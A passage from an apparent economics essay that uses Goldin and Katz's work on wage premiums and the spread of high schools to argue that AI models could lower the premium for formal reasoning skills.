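| 1960–80 | 3.77% | 3.74% | −0.02% |
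| 1980–2005 | 2.00% | 3.48% | +0.90% |

Demand grew slightly more slowly after 1980 than before. The premium rose because the supply of graduates grew more slowly. Goldin and Katz can't observe demand, so they inferred it from the other two columns. Anything else that widened pay gaps, such as weaker unions, would therefore count as demand. Card and DiNardo's criticism also applies here.

In 1890, ordinary American office workers, whose jobs generally required a high-school education, earned almost twice as much as factory workers. By the late 1920s they earned about one and a half times as much, even though office employment was growing fast, according to Goldin and Katz's *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* (1995). High schools were spreading across the country, and the share of young people who finished rose from less than a tenth in 1910 to about half in 1940. The pay gap took some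 thirty or forty years to narrow, and most of the people who crossed it were the children of those on the lower-paid side.

Some formal reasoning skills might spread quickly, because short lessons on obligations improved people's reasoning about business rules. The kind of reasoning Lamport wants, about programs whose steps can interleave in thousands of ways, would probably take years of taught courses. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps growing at the pace METR reports, it will double about 13 times during a four-year degree, so students can hardly choose a course based on which skills will be scarce when they finish.

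In the race between education and technology that Goldin and Katz describe, only schools add to the supply of skill. Earlier machines could do a weaver's handwork or a clerk's arithmetic, but when reasoning about rules was scarce, the only way to get more of it was to teach more people. AI can add to that supply itself. If models learn to find the gaps in a specification as well as a trained person does, the wage premium for that skill would fall even if nobody new learned it, as the premium for weaving did when the power loom arrived.
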